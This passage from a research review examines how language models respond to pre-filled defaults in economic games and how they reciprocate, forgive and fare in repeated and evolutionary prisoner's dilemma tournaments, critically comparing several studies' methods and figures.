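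They also describe 26 as indefensible, so that a model could choose it only by following the default, but that is a little too strong. If the other three players took 40 tokens between them, 26 would be the most profitable choice. People who saw no default in the earlier human experiment took about 14 tokens each, so 26 is close to the best reply to ordinary players. It is still a good test, because net pull subtracts the probability that a model already gave 26 for reasons other than the default.

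Montero-Porras and colleagues report that the permissive sentence reduced the pull of every default in the resource game, including 26, but their figures for individual models are less consistent. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano chose 26 more often with the permissive sentence than with the neutral one. Across the six models with data for both sentences, the average probability of choosing 26 was 0.45 with the permissive sentence and 0.41 with the neutral one. The effect was much clearer for 18, where the average fell from 0.88 with the neutral sentence to 0.41 with the permissive one.

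A default might also have more influence when it contradicts the model's own choice. A case counts as "agreement" if the pre-filled value is the one to which the model already gave the highest probability among the tested values, and as "conflict" otherwise. With the neutral sentence, the average net pull in the resource game was 0.58 in conflict cases and 0.25 in agreement cases. In the threshold game, it was 0.50 and 0.25.

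Part of this gap follows from the measure, because a model that already gives a value 70% probability can add no more than 30 points to it. The agreement label is also unreliable. Of the defaults tested in the resource game, GPT-5.4 was most likely to choose 30 on its own, but pre-filling 30 raised its probability by 95 points. That probability can't have been above 5% beforehand, so the model's usual answer must have been a number that the researchers didn't test as a default.

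The pull was weaker in both games when the models could answer only 0, 15 or 30 instead of any whole number up to 30. Montero-Porras and colleagues propose that each of the three options already has a stronger justification of its own, so a suggestion has less influence. The limit on the measure may also contribute, since a model that must choose one of three numbers gives each a higher probability from the start.

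The cooperative default moved models more than people, while the selfish default moved them slightly less. In the earlier human experiment, participants took 14.4 tokens on average without a default, 12.9 with a default of 11 and 19.8 with a default of 23, so they moved 44% of the way to the cooperative default and 63% of the way to the selfish one. The models moved 110% of the way to 11, ending slightly below it on average, but only 59% of the way to 23. The effect on people faded over later rounds once the default was gone. The models made only one choice, so we can't tell whether the effect would fade for them too.

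### Advice or an accident of phrasing

Wording may affect the choice because it carries real information about the default. "The system suggests 18" implies that somebody recommends the number, while an invitation to select any number implies that whoever set the default doesn't care. A chooser who treats defaults as advice, as McKenzie and colleagues think people do, should follow the default more in the first case than in the second. Or the models may react to the phrasing itself, much as they would to an irrelevant change in the prompt.

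Some of the results fit the first interpretation. In the resource game, the instructive sentence had a much stronger average pull than the permissive one. Llama's response also depended on which number was suggested. With the neutral sentence, it chose a pre-filled 18 with 99% probability, but a pre-filled 26 with only 1%. A model that just copied numbers from its prompt would have accepted both.

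Other results are hard to explain as a response to information. The neutral and explicit sentences mean practically the same thing, since both say that the number is already filled in and can be changed. Yet the average pull in the resource game was 0.53 with the neutral sentence and 0.70 with the explicit one, and GPT-5.4's probability of choosing 26 rose from 0.27 to 0.88. The explicit sentence repeats the number, which may have made the model more likely to output it, but the permissive sentence repeats it too, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. In the threshold game, the instructive sentence had a weaker pull than the neutral one, although advice should strengthen the pull. Permission to choose freely cut GPT-5.1's probability of following a default of 18 from 0.87 to 0.22, but the model still chose the much more harmful 26 almost every time when that was the default.

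The evidence therefore favours a mixture of causes, with incidental wording playing a large part. Models also change how they play when experimenters reword games that contain no default, so some of the variation may not be specific to defaults.

A cleaner experiment would keep the sentence fixed and vary who set the default and why. The prompt could attribute the same number to an adviser who is paid according to the player's earnings, to a rival who profits when the player loses, or to a random number generator. If models treat a default as advice, its pull should be strong in the first case and disappear in the last. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison. Cherep and colleagues explained how the game picked the default basket but never changed the rule, and the shop and the two games with pre-filled numbers gave the models no reason for the default.

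## How models answer cooperation and defection in repeated games

A partner in a repeated game can react to a model's choices, so a choice that earns points in one round may lose more in the next. A default stays the same whatever a model chooses, and the scripted peers in most conformity experiments don't react to its answers. Reciprocity is a rule for dealing with partners that react, and researchers test it in models mostly with the prisoner's dilemma.

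### The game and the strategies

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play the game with these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 points each | 0 for the player, 5 for the partner |
| **Player defects** | 5 for the player, 0 for the partner | 1 point each |

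As in any prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more in a single round, here 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. In the repeated version, each player sees the earlier moves before choosing again. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperation earns 5 points and then 0, one point less in total than cooperating in both rounds.

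A reactive strategy depends only on the partner's last move, so two probabilities describe it. It cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperates and with probability q, a measure of forgiveness, after the partner defects. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call the difference p − q the degree of reciprocity.

| Strategy | p | q | Degree of reciprocity |
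|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in three | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Two other well-known strategies don't fit on this scale. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs (5 or 3) and switches otherwise. Its next move therefore depends on both players' last moves.

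Wolfe and Plotkin's equations show why a partner's degree of reciprocity matters more than how often the partner cooperates. Suppose that cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. If the player cooperates in a share x of rounds, a reactive partner will in the long run cooperate in a share q + (p − q)x. Each extra act of cooperation therefore costs c and brings back b(p − q), so it pays only if

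p − q > c/b

Neither a partner that always cooperates nor one that always defects meets this condition, and defecting earns the most against either. The condition doesn't hold exactly for Affonso's payoffs, where cooperating earns 2 points less than defecting against a cooperator and 1 point less against a defector, but similar reasoning applies.

An agent's overall cooperation rate is a poor measure of reciprocity. An agent that cooperates in 90% of rounds may be reciprocating with friendly partners, or it may cooperate with everybody. To tell which, an experimenter has to see what the agent does after a partner defects. The most direct test would be to take one record of a game, change only the partner's last move, and compare the agent's probability of cooperating in the two versions. Whether reciprocity helps the agent depends on the partner, because retaliation is pointless against one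 that won't respond to it.

### A partner who defects once

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) tested GPT-4 in a ten-round game against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. The payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. GPT-4 never cooperated with the program again after the defection.

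The result held under many changes to the prompt. Akata and colleagues changed the order and labels of the options, expressed the payoffs as points, dollars or coins, lengthened the game, and added cover stories such as a cooking competition. In all combinations of order, labels and units except two that used coins, the two players both cooperated at most 10% of the time.

GPT-4 nevertheless scored higher by not forgiving, because the program kept cooperating even when GPT-4 defected. Over the last nine rounds, defecting earns 90 points against this partner and cooperating earns 72. When GPT-4 was told in the prompt that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which earns the maximum of 95. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that defection is the standard prediction when both players know the number of rounds. Forgiveness would have been worth more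 with a partner that stopped cooperating when GPT-4 defected.

GPT-4 started to cooperate again when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. People also become more forgiving when they hear this. Becoming more forgiving makes sense in principle, because an accidental defection is weaker evidence about the partner's next move than a deliberate one. Against this program, though, cooperating again raised the two players' joint score but lowered GPT-4's own.

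In another game, the "Battle of the Sexes", each player prefers a different option, but both earn nothing unless they choose the same one. GPT-4 could earn 10 points in a round for a match on its favourite and 7 for a match on the other option. Its partner alternated between the two, as people often do in this game, but GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite. That earns 50 points over ten rounds, compared with 85 for following the alternation. Yet when Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round onwards. In a related result, Chu and Huang found that some newer models still chose badly after being given the correct probabilities about a partner.

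### Partners of varying hostility

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability between 0 and 1. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the prompt showed the last ten rounds. They ran 100 games for each setting.

Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 all cooperated more with opponents that cooperated more often. Llama 2 almost never cooperated when its opponent did so in 40% of rounds or fewer, but its cooperation rose steeply once the opponent's rate reached 60% to 70%. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds even with hostile opponents, but not in every round with an opponent that always cooperated. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds with every opponent except the one that always cooperated, with which it cooperated in almost every round.

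Fontana and colleagues also scored the models on traits that Robert Axelrod had used to analyse successful strategies in this game. A nice player is not the first to defect, a forgiving one returns to cooperation after the opponent does, and a retaliatory one defects immediately after an unprovoked defection. Tit-for-tat has all three traits, but no model combined them, however often its opponent defected. When opponents defected less than 30% of the time, for example, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving but seldom retaliated. A model could easily be nice against an opponent that usually defected, since the opponent would probably defect first.

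These opponents ignored everything the model did, so neither retaliation nor forgiveness could influence them. A player interested only in points should have defected throughout. Llama 3, which Fontana and colleagues describe as exploitative, came closest to this, but it cooperated with the one opponent that always cooperated, even though it could have exploited that opponent in every round. The models couldn't know at the start that the opponent was random, so it was reasonable to begin with some reciprocity. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept adjusting their cooperation to the opponent's rate, which resembles reciprocity but lost them points here.

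### Keeping a partner or changing partners

Reciprocity makes sense only if the players will meet again. In a 2022 experiment led by Eladio Montero-Porras, people who played 100 rounds with the same partner cooperated 56.1% of the time, while those whose partners changed between rounds cooperated 28.5% of the time. Gao and Raffo (2026) repeated the comparison with five small open models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*.

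Their payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, so cooperating always lowered the player's score by 1 point and raised the partner's by 3, and the condition from Wolfe and Plotkin applies exactly. Cooperating earns more than defecting with a lasting partner whose degree of reciprocity is above one third. When partners keep changing, defecting earns more because the next partner doesn't react to how the player treated the last one.

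Unlike people, most of the models didn't cooperate much more with a fixed partner than with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Falcon 7B cooperated more than 87% of the time in both. Gemma 7B's rate dropped only from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%. Qwen earned 300 points with changing partners, so those partners also cooperated in every round. It would have earned 400 by always defecting against the same moves.

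Qwen cooperated on all 100 moves with a fixed partner, but this provides no evidence about reciprocity because the partner never defected. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation would all have produced the same moves.

Other features of the design may have made the models less responsive. Gao and Raffo told each model that it was a human "with limited ability to compute optimal strategies" and that the history was "for reference only, not a rule to follow". In the condition with changing partners, the other player also had no memory, so the conditions differed in more than whether the partner stayed the same. Gao and Raffo leave to future work both independent repetitions and an analysis of how models respond to cooperation and defection. The study gives good reason to doubt that these small models cooperate for the reasons people do, but it doesn't measure p or q.

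### Newer models and the last round

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers against each other and against fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate and always defect. The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In trust games, where one player sends money that is tripled and the other decides how much to return, GPT-5 Nano also had the lowest trust score (0.03) and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest (0.66).

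Rates changed a great deal between generations. OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 mini, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A developer who replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini would therefore get an agent that defects about 94% of the time where the old one defected half the time. (Affonso writes that the new agent would defect 33 times more often, which can't be right.)

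These averages combine results against very different opponents. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in every round with an unconditional cooperator but only in the first with an unconditional defector, so its average depends on its opponents. Behaviour in the last round is more informative, because the prompt stated that there would be ten rounds and no partner can punish a defection in the tenth. People still cooperate about 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

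| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% to 100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 2.7% | below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time up to the ninth round and then stopped completely. This pattern fits a player that keeps up a good reputation while it is useful, not one with a constant tendency to cooperate. However, the model could also have learned from game theory texts that defecting in the last round is the expected move.

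Affonso suggests that the recent Claude models may cooperate as an end in itself, because most of their final moves were still cooperative. But tit-for-tat and grim trigger also cooperate in the last round if the partner has cooperated so far. The decline in cooperation from almost 100% to 57% could also come from reciprocity, since an agent that answers defection with defection will cooperate less as it discovers which partners are hostile. Affonso also sorted the models into four types by their p and q values, so their responses to the partner's last move differed.

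### Inferring a strategy from ten moves

Researchers can also classify an agent's moves by the known strategy they most resemble. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a neural network on generated games to recognise four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. It identified the strategy correctly about 94% of the time, even when random errors changed 5% of the moves. They then applied it to ten-round games between language models and kept only classifications with at least 90% confidence.

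No model followed a single strategy. Mistral Large was split among tit-for-tat (29.9%), always cooperate (26.1%), win-stay, lose-shift (24.3%) and always defect (19.7%). GPT-4o resembled win-stay, lose-shift in 34.1% of cases, always cooperate in 26.4% and always defect in 10.2%, the lowest share of any model, leaving about 29% for tit-for-tat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's largest shares were always cooperate (31.7%) and win-stay, lose-shift (29.6%).

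Llama 3.1 405B had the largest share for any one strategy, with 46.5% for win-stay, lose-shift. Flint Ashery and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the 70B version, which kept its letter after a match and changed it after a mismatch.

The percentages depend heavily on how Huynh and colleagues labelled ambiguous games. If two agents cooperate for ten rounds, their moves fit always cooperate, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift equally well. Such games received every label that fit, so a cooperative pair adds to the share of all three strategies even though there is no evidence of how either agent would answer a defection. Many of the prompts also gave agents a cooperative or selfish personality, which would affect their moves.

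The write-up contradicts itself in places. In the results section, Llama prefers win-stay, lose-shift, but in the conclusion it often plays always-defect. In the main text, unconditional defection is most common with Arabic prompts, followed by Vietnamese, but in the appendix it is most common with English prompts. The estimates suggest that the models play a mix of strategies, but the exact shares deserve little trust.

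### Responding to the partner or repeating oneself

Even p and q can mislead when estimated from recorded games. Two agents that always repeat their own last move will cooperate in every round if both start by cooperating, and defect in every round if both start by defecting. In the record of such games, each agent always cooperates after its partner cooperated and always defects after its partner defected. This looks exactly like tit-for-tat, although neither agent responds to the other.

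*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) avoids this mistake by calculating the probability of cooperation after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Reciprocity is then the effect of the partner's last move, averaged over the agent's own last move. Persistence is the effect of the agent's own last move, averaged over the partner's. For strategies that play without errors, the calculation gives these values:

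| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the agent defected | After both defected | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeat own last move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

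Win-stay, lose-shift scores zero on both measures even though it responds to its partner in every round, because its response depends on the combination of both players' previous moves. A low reciprocity score therefore does not prove that an agent ignores its partner.

Persistence, the tendency of a model to repeat its own moves, was stronger than reciprocity in all five models tested. The margin was modest in Claude and much larger in the others. Reciprocity was still positive in four models, which cooperated more after a partner's cooperation than after a defection, even after accounting for persistence. It was negative in Qwen. This is the clearest evidence here that some models reciprocate, but the analysis doesn't establish what causes their cooperation.

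Persistence can be useful, since an agent that changes its strategy at every move is hard to cooperate with. It could arise because the prompt contains the model's earlier moves and the model continues the pattern. Ni and Zou's conformity experiment is consistent with this explanation, since Qwen3.5-4B seldom switched to the group's answer while its own first answer was visible to it.

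## How model strategies fare in evolutionary and noisy tournaments

An agent can reciprocate reliably and still gain little from it. The benefit depends on which partners the agent meets, how long it plays with each and how often errors change a move. Researchers can vary all three in tournaments.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had every program play every other. Tit-for-tat won the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and then a second with 63, even though its first win was widely known. Axelrod credited its niceness, retaliation and forgiveness, the traits that Fontana and colleagues later looked for in models. He added that it is simple and doesn't try to outscore its partner.

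Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code of the second tournament and ran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's more elaborate variant, which could break out of long exchanges of retaliation, won 31%, so Axelrod's single run could easily have produced a different winner. The field also suited tit-for-tat, because many entrants had written programs that would cooperate well with it, and the average program cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues enlarged the field to 272 strategies, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top 16. Most of the leaders were strategies that researchers had trained by computer instead of writing by hand.

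In an evolutionary tournament, strategies that score well in one phase get more copies in the next population, and strategies that score badly get fewer or die out. The copies could represent users who switch to whichever agent earns more. A strategy that exploits naive cooperators may do well at first and then decline because those cooperators die out.

### When reciprocity pays

Two calculations show when tit-for-tat is worth playing. Both use Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Affonso later used with language models.

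Suppose that after each round the match continues with probability w. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points at first and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one. The defection therefore fails to pay only if

3w ≥ 2, or w ≥ 2/3

A player who defects in every round also gains 2 points at first, but then loses 2 in each later round by scoring 1 instead of 3. If w is the chance of another round, an average of w/(1 − w) further rounds follow, so permanent defection has no advantage once w reaches 1/2. A single defection is harder to deter, so tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation only if w is at least 2/3, which means matches average three rounds or more.

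The second calculation concerns noise, meaning random errors that turn an intended move into its opposite. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round while the first cooperates, then they swap roles, and the alternation goes on until another error happens. That error is equally likely to restore cooperation or to tip both players into mutual defection. Over a long match, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes, so each player cooperates half the time and earns on average

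(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25

instead of 3. Making errors rarer only delays the decline. According to Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Molander had already shown in 1985 that arbitrarily small error rates are enough to undo tit-for-tat.

Forgiveness repairs the damage, but too much of it invites exploitation. If a player forgives a defection with probability q, a partner who defects once still gains 2 points and then loses 3 with probability 1 − q. The partner has no net gain on average only if 3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so the player can safely forgive at most one defection in three. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund derived this limit for generous tit-for-tat in 1992, for long matches in which errors are rare. If the match continues after each round with probability w, the condition becomes 3w(1 − q) ≥ 2, which lowers the limit to 26% when w is 0.9 and 11% when w is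 0.75. When w is below 2/3, even a player who never forgives can't deter the defection.

A player could instead try to judge whether a defection was an accident. Mahadew and Shock show that if one move in ten goes wrong, a defection is more likely accidental than deliberate only if the player was already over 90% sure that the partner meant to cooperate. They simulated programs, not language models, that reason this way. These did better against tit-for-tat than programs that treated every move as intended, except at the highest error rate. But when two of them played each other, cooperation collapsed as the error rate rose from 10% to 15%, because each came to treat the other's retaliation as hostile.

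### Models among the classic strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put models into evolutionary tournaments with ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a player that moves at random. Most tournaments began with two copies of each of the 12 players and ran for five phases. Before each move, the model received a prompt with the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after that round, the moves so far, and instructions to explain its reasoning and choose. The models made almost 32,000 decisions over seven tournaments.

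The newer pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, played in four settings:

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini: cooperation | Gemini: copies in phase 5 | GPT-4o mini: cooperation | GPT-4o mini: copies in phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 2 | 87.6% | 3 |
| 25% | 76.8% | 2 | 87.1% | 2 |
| 75% | 2.2% | 16 | 95.7% | 0 |
| 10%, with a random player put back in every phase | 84.4% | 3 | 87.3% | 2 |

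When each round has a 10% or 25% chance of being the last, the match is likely enough to continue for tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation. At 75%, the average match lasts 1.3 rounds, and defecting is the better choice even against grim trigger. Gemini roughly followed this pattern, cooperating more when matches were likely to continue. GPT-4o mini instead cooperated most when matches were most likely to end. Its copies died out after the second phase. By the fourth phase, only Gemini and a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting remained.

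The older models differed in the same way. When the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%.

These settings are too far apart to show where Gemini switches. A run with a 40% chance of ending would be informative, because grim trigger can still deter defection there but tit-for-tat can't. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, with small populations. They treat the 25% setting as a natural equilibrium because no strategy gained or lost a copy in that run. But the selection rule rounds to whole copies, so the population can stay the same even when some strategies do better than others. A strategy with two copies, for example, normally has to score about 12% above average to gain a third.

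The models' responses to the previous round look less like tit-for-tat than their cooperation rates suggest. In the 10% setting, both models cooperated 99% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation. After cooperating with a partner who defected, GPT-4o mini cooperated 15.5% of the time and Gemini 3.4%. After defecting against a partner who cooperated, GPT-4o mini cooperated only 33% of the time and Gemini 20%. Tit-for-tat would always cooperate in that last case and grim trigger never would, so both models were closer to grim trigger.

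In the seventh tournament, Claude 3 Haiku joined Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, the random player and a program that estimates its opponent's strategy by Bayes' rule. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating after 63% of the defections against it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Claude's rate was well above the safe limit of 26%, but excess forgiveness does little harm when few opponents exploit it, and Claude still went from four copies to five. GPT-4o mini fell to three, while Gemini and the Bayesian program each rose to six.

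### A random opponent is not noise

Payne and Alloui-Cros call the fourth setting in the table a mutation run and describe it as noisy. GPT-4o mini's forgiveness rate rose from 15.5% in the ordinary 10% run to 23.4% in this one, and Gemini's rose from 3.4% to 11.0%. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as adaptation and call Gemini the more flexible model. They also write that Gemini finished with four copies, but their table shows three.

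Each model in this experiment saw only the current match, and its prompt gave the same 10% chance of ending as before, so it could not adapt to the run as a whole. The change must come from the mix of opponents it met, or from chance.

Forgiving a random player achieves nothing, because its next move doesn't depend on what the model does. A model that always defects against it earns 3 points a round on average, and one that always cooperates earns 1.5. In a noisy game, a partner that follows a rule may have meant to cooperate when it defected, and one forgiving move can end a long exchange of retaliation. Putting the random player back in every phase therefore tests whether a model can recognise a partner that is not worth cooperating with. Testing forgiveness requires a reciprocating partner whose moves are sometimes changed by error.

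### What the written reasons add

The models' explanations help explain the difference between Gemini and GPT-4o mini. Two other models classified a sample of about a tenth of these explanations. Gemini mentioned the length of the match in 95% of its classified explanations and GPT-4o mini in 76%. In the 75% setting, Gemini mentioned it in 146 of 148 explanations and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10, though ten explanations are too few to say much.

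Models sometimes mentioned the chance that a match would end but didn't use it in their decision. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini correctly gave this chance as 75%, then decided to cooperate because this "could foster trust" if the game continued. In the only classified case where Gemini mentioned the match length in that setting and still cooperated, it had wrongly calculated that the match would last four rounds on average.

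Payne and Alloui-Cros take such mistakes as evidence that the explanation shapes the move. They argue that if Gemini had chosen a move first and then invented a reason, the error should not have changed its choice. This inference is reasonable, but the same inclination to cooperate could have produced both the faulty sum and the move. Editing the explanation and seeing whether the move changes would be a stronger test.

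### Strategies written in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, did include errors in execution. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote complete strategies in plain language rather than choosing moves one at a time, and GPT-4o turned these into code. The prompt asked for an aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategy, and each model wrote 25 of each kind under each of three prompt styles. The default style describes the game directly, the second has the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt, and the third disguises the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds. In the noisy matches, each player's move had a 10% chance of flipping.

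The next table shows the average points per round when two cooperative strategies met. The last three rows, calculated from the payoffs, give the scores of simple rules under the same conditions.

| Players | No errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default prompt | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o, story | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default prompt | 2.99 | 2.07 |
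| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewritten | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, story | 2.64 | 2.51 |
| Two tit-for-tat players | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Two generous players who forgive one defection in three | 3.00 | 2.74 |
| Two players who always try to cooperate | 3.00 | 2.89 |

GPT-4o's cooperative strategies handled errors nearly as well as generous tit-for-tat. Two of Claude's three sets almost matched plain tit-for-tat without errors but did worse than it with them. Willis and colleagues found that Claude's strategies, unlike GPT-4o's, often compared their own total score with the opponent's. This may partly explain the drop, since an error can put a well-meaning partner ahead and trigger retaliation. Claude's strategies recovered much of the loss when the prompt was written as a story, which Willis and colleagues attribute to a better grasp of accidental harm in realistic situations.

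In games without errors, aggressive strategies mostly lowered their own scores. GPT-4o's default aggressive strategies earned 2.09 points a round against cooperative strategies, while cooperative strategies earned 3.00 with each other. Aggression scored higher than cooperation only against another aggressive strategy, by 1.81 to 1.55. Both models' aggressive strategies also did poorly against 11 standard human-written programs, although rewriting made GPT-4o's considerably stronger.

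Willis and colleagues then simulated selection in populations of 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. All agents played each other, and then a copy of one agent replaced another chosen at random, with higher scorers more likely to be copied. This repeated until only one attitude remained. If the attitudes were equally successful, each would take over in a fraction of simulations equal to its share of the starting population. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The figures below are the share of simulations that ended with only aggressive agents, averaged over all models and prompt styles.

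| Aggressive agents at the start | Expected if attitude made no difference | Willis, no errors | Willis, 10% errors | Zúñiga Bolívar, no errors | Zúñiga Bolívar, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 13% | 23% | 13% | 29% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 46% | 57% | 42% | 65% |

In both studies, aggressive strategies usually lost out when moves were carried out without errors. Noise removed much or nearly all of that disadvantage but didn't give them an advantage. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors make aggressive players harder to identify, because a defection no longer proves bad intent. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote its strategies, cooperative ones earned 0.68 points more than aggressive ones against a cooperative opponent without errors, but only 0.03 more with errors. Selection has little effect on a gap that small, so the winner is decided almost at random, with odds set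 by how common each strategy was at the start.

Individual models varied around these averages. When simulations included errors and started with eight aggressive agents, aggression took over in 77% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the story prompt and 52% for GPT-5.4 Mini with the default prompt. *Not a Monolith* (2026) applies the same method to models from four Chinese developers and also finds that their equilibria differ. Zúñiga Bolívar tested whether newer models handle errors better. Errors lowered the share of cooperative outcomes by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

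Chance also has a large effect in populations of 12. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulated simple strategies without language models and found that populations of 1,000 could reach full cooperation in games where populations of 100 often failed to. In small populations, reciprocators tended to drift towards forgiving every defection, after which defectors could take over.

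### Other tests

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, report that models matched or beat the best of 240 classic strategies. The games had no noise, so every move was carried out as chosen, and the paper's account of the results is unreliable. The researchers write in one place that the models adapted to a change in the opponent's strategy more slowly than people did, and in another that they adapted faster. Only ten people took part. The results table also shows the models scoring 4.25 points while cooperating 81% of the time. If those are points per round, the score is impossible, because a player who cooperates that often can average at most about 3.4.

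A smaller experiment in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) shows what a model does when a partner defects and then makes amends. Two players each choose a quantity, and their joint profit is highest when both choose 3.75. In the sixth round, the experimenters raised the partner's quantity to 5.625, and the model responded with 5.0. When they cut the partner's quantity to 2.5 in the next round, the model returned to 3.75. The model reciprocated and forgave quickly, but the partner's concession gave it a clear reason to forgive, which a player does not have after an accidental defection.

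Akata and colleagues came closer to testing noise. When they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started to cooperate again, but that player defected only once, by design. None of these experiments has models choose move by move while real errors affect both players, which is the situation where forgiveness matters most.

### Playing from the textbook

The models' training data must include a great deal about Axelrod's work, so their success might come from recall. Payne and Alloui-Cros give three reasons to doubt this. Random endings and unfamiliar opponents make each match new, models presumably trained on the same literature play differently, and the models' explanations address the particular opponent they face.

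These points count against the idea that models replay recorded matches. They are weaker evidence against the idea that models apply general lessons from the literature, such as to start by cooperating, retaliate and forgive. Two models could learn the same lessons from their training data and still weigh them differently after post-training. Gemini's switch to defection is also consistent with this idea, since textbooks recommend defecting when a game is played only once. Gemini's explanation with the miscalculated match length includes a recommendation of tit-for-tat by name and cites its record in repeated games. Similarly, when Willis and colleagues replaced the game with a story in their prompt, the models still wrote recognisable game-theory strategies.

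A rule learned from the literature can be a working heuristic if the model uses it where it fits. GPT-4o mini's cooperation, whatever its source, did not fit matches that were almost certain to end. Gemini's play did fit the settings it faced, but those settings favoured a player that knew the literature. Payne and Alloui-Cros filled their tournaments with published strategies, and they, Willis and colleagues, and Zúñiga Bolívar all used Axelrod's payoffs.

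Changing one of those payoffs would show whether a model is calculating from them or only recognising a famous game. If the match has a 25% chance of ending after each round, a single defection against tit-for-tat gains 2 points and then loses 2.25 on average, so cooperating is better. Raising the top payoff from 5 to 5.5 increases the gain to 2.5 and makes the defection worthwhile. A model that calculates should then cooperate less with a partner it has identified as tit-for-tat, while one that only recognises the game should behave as before.

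## How wording changes play when payoffs do not

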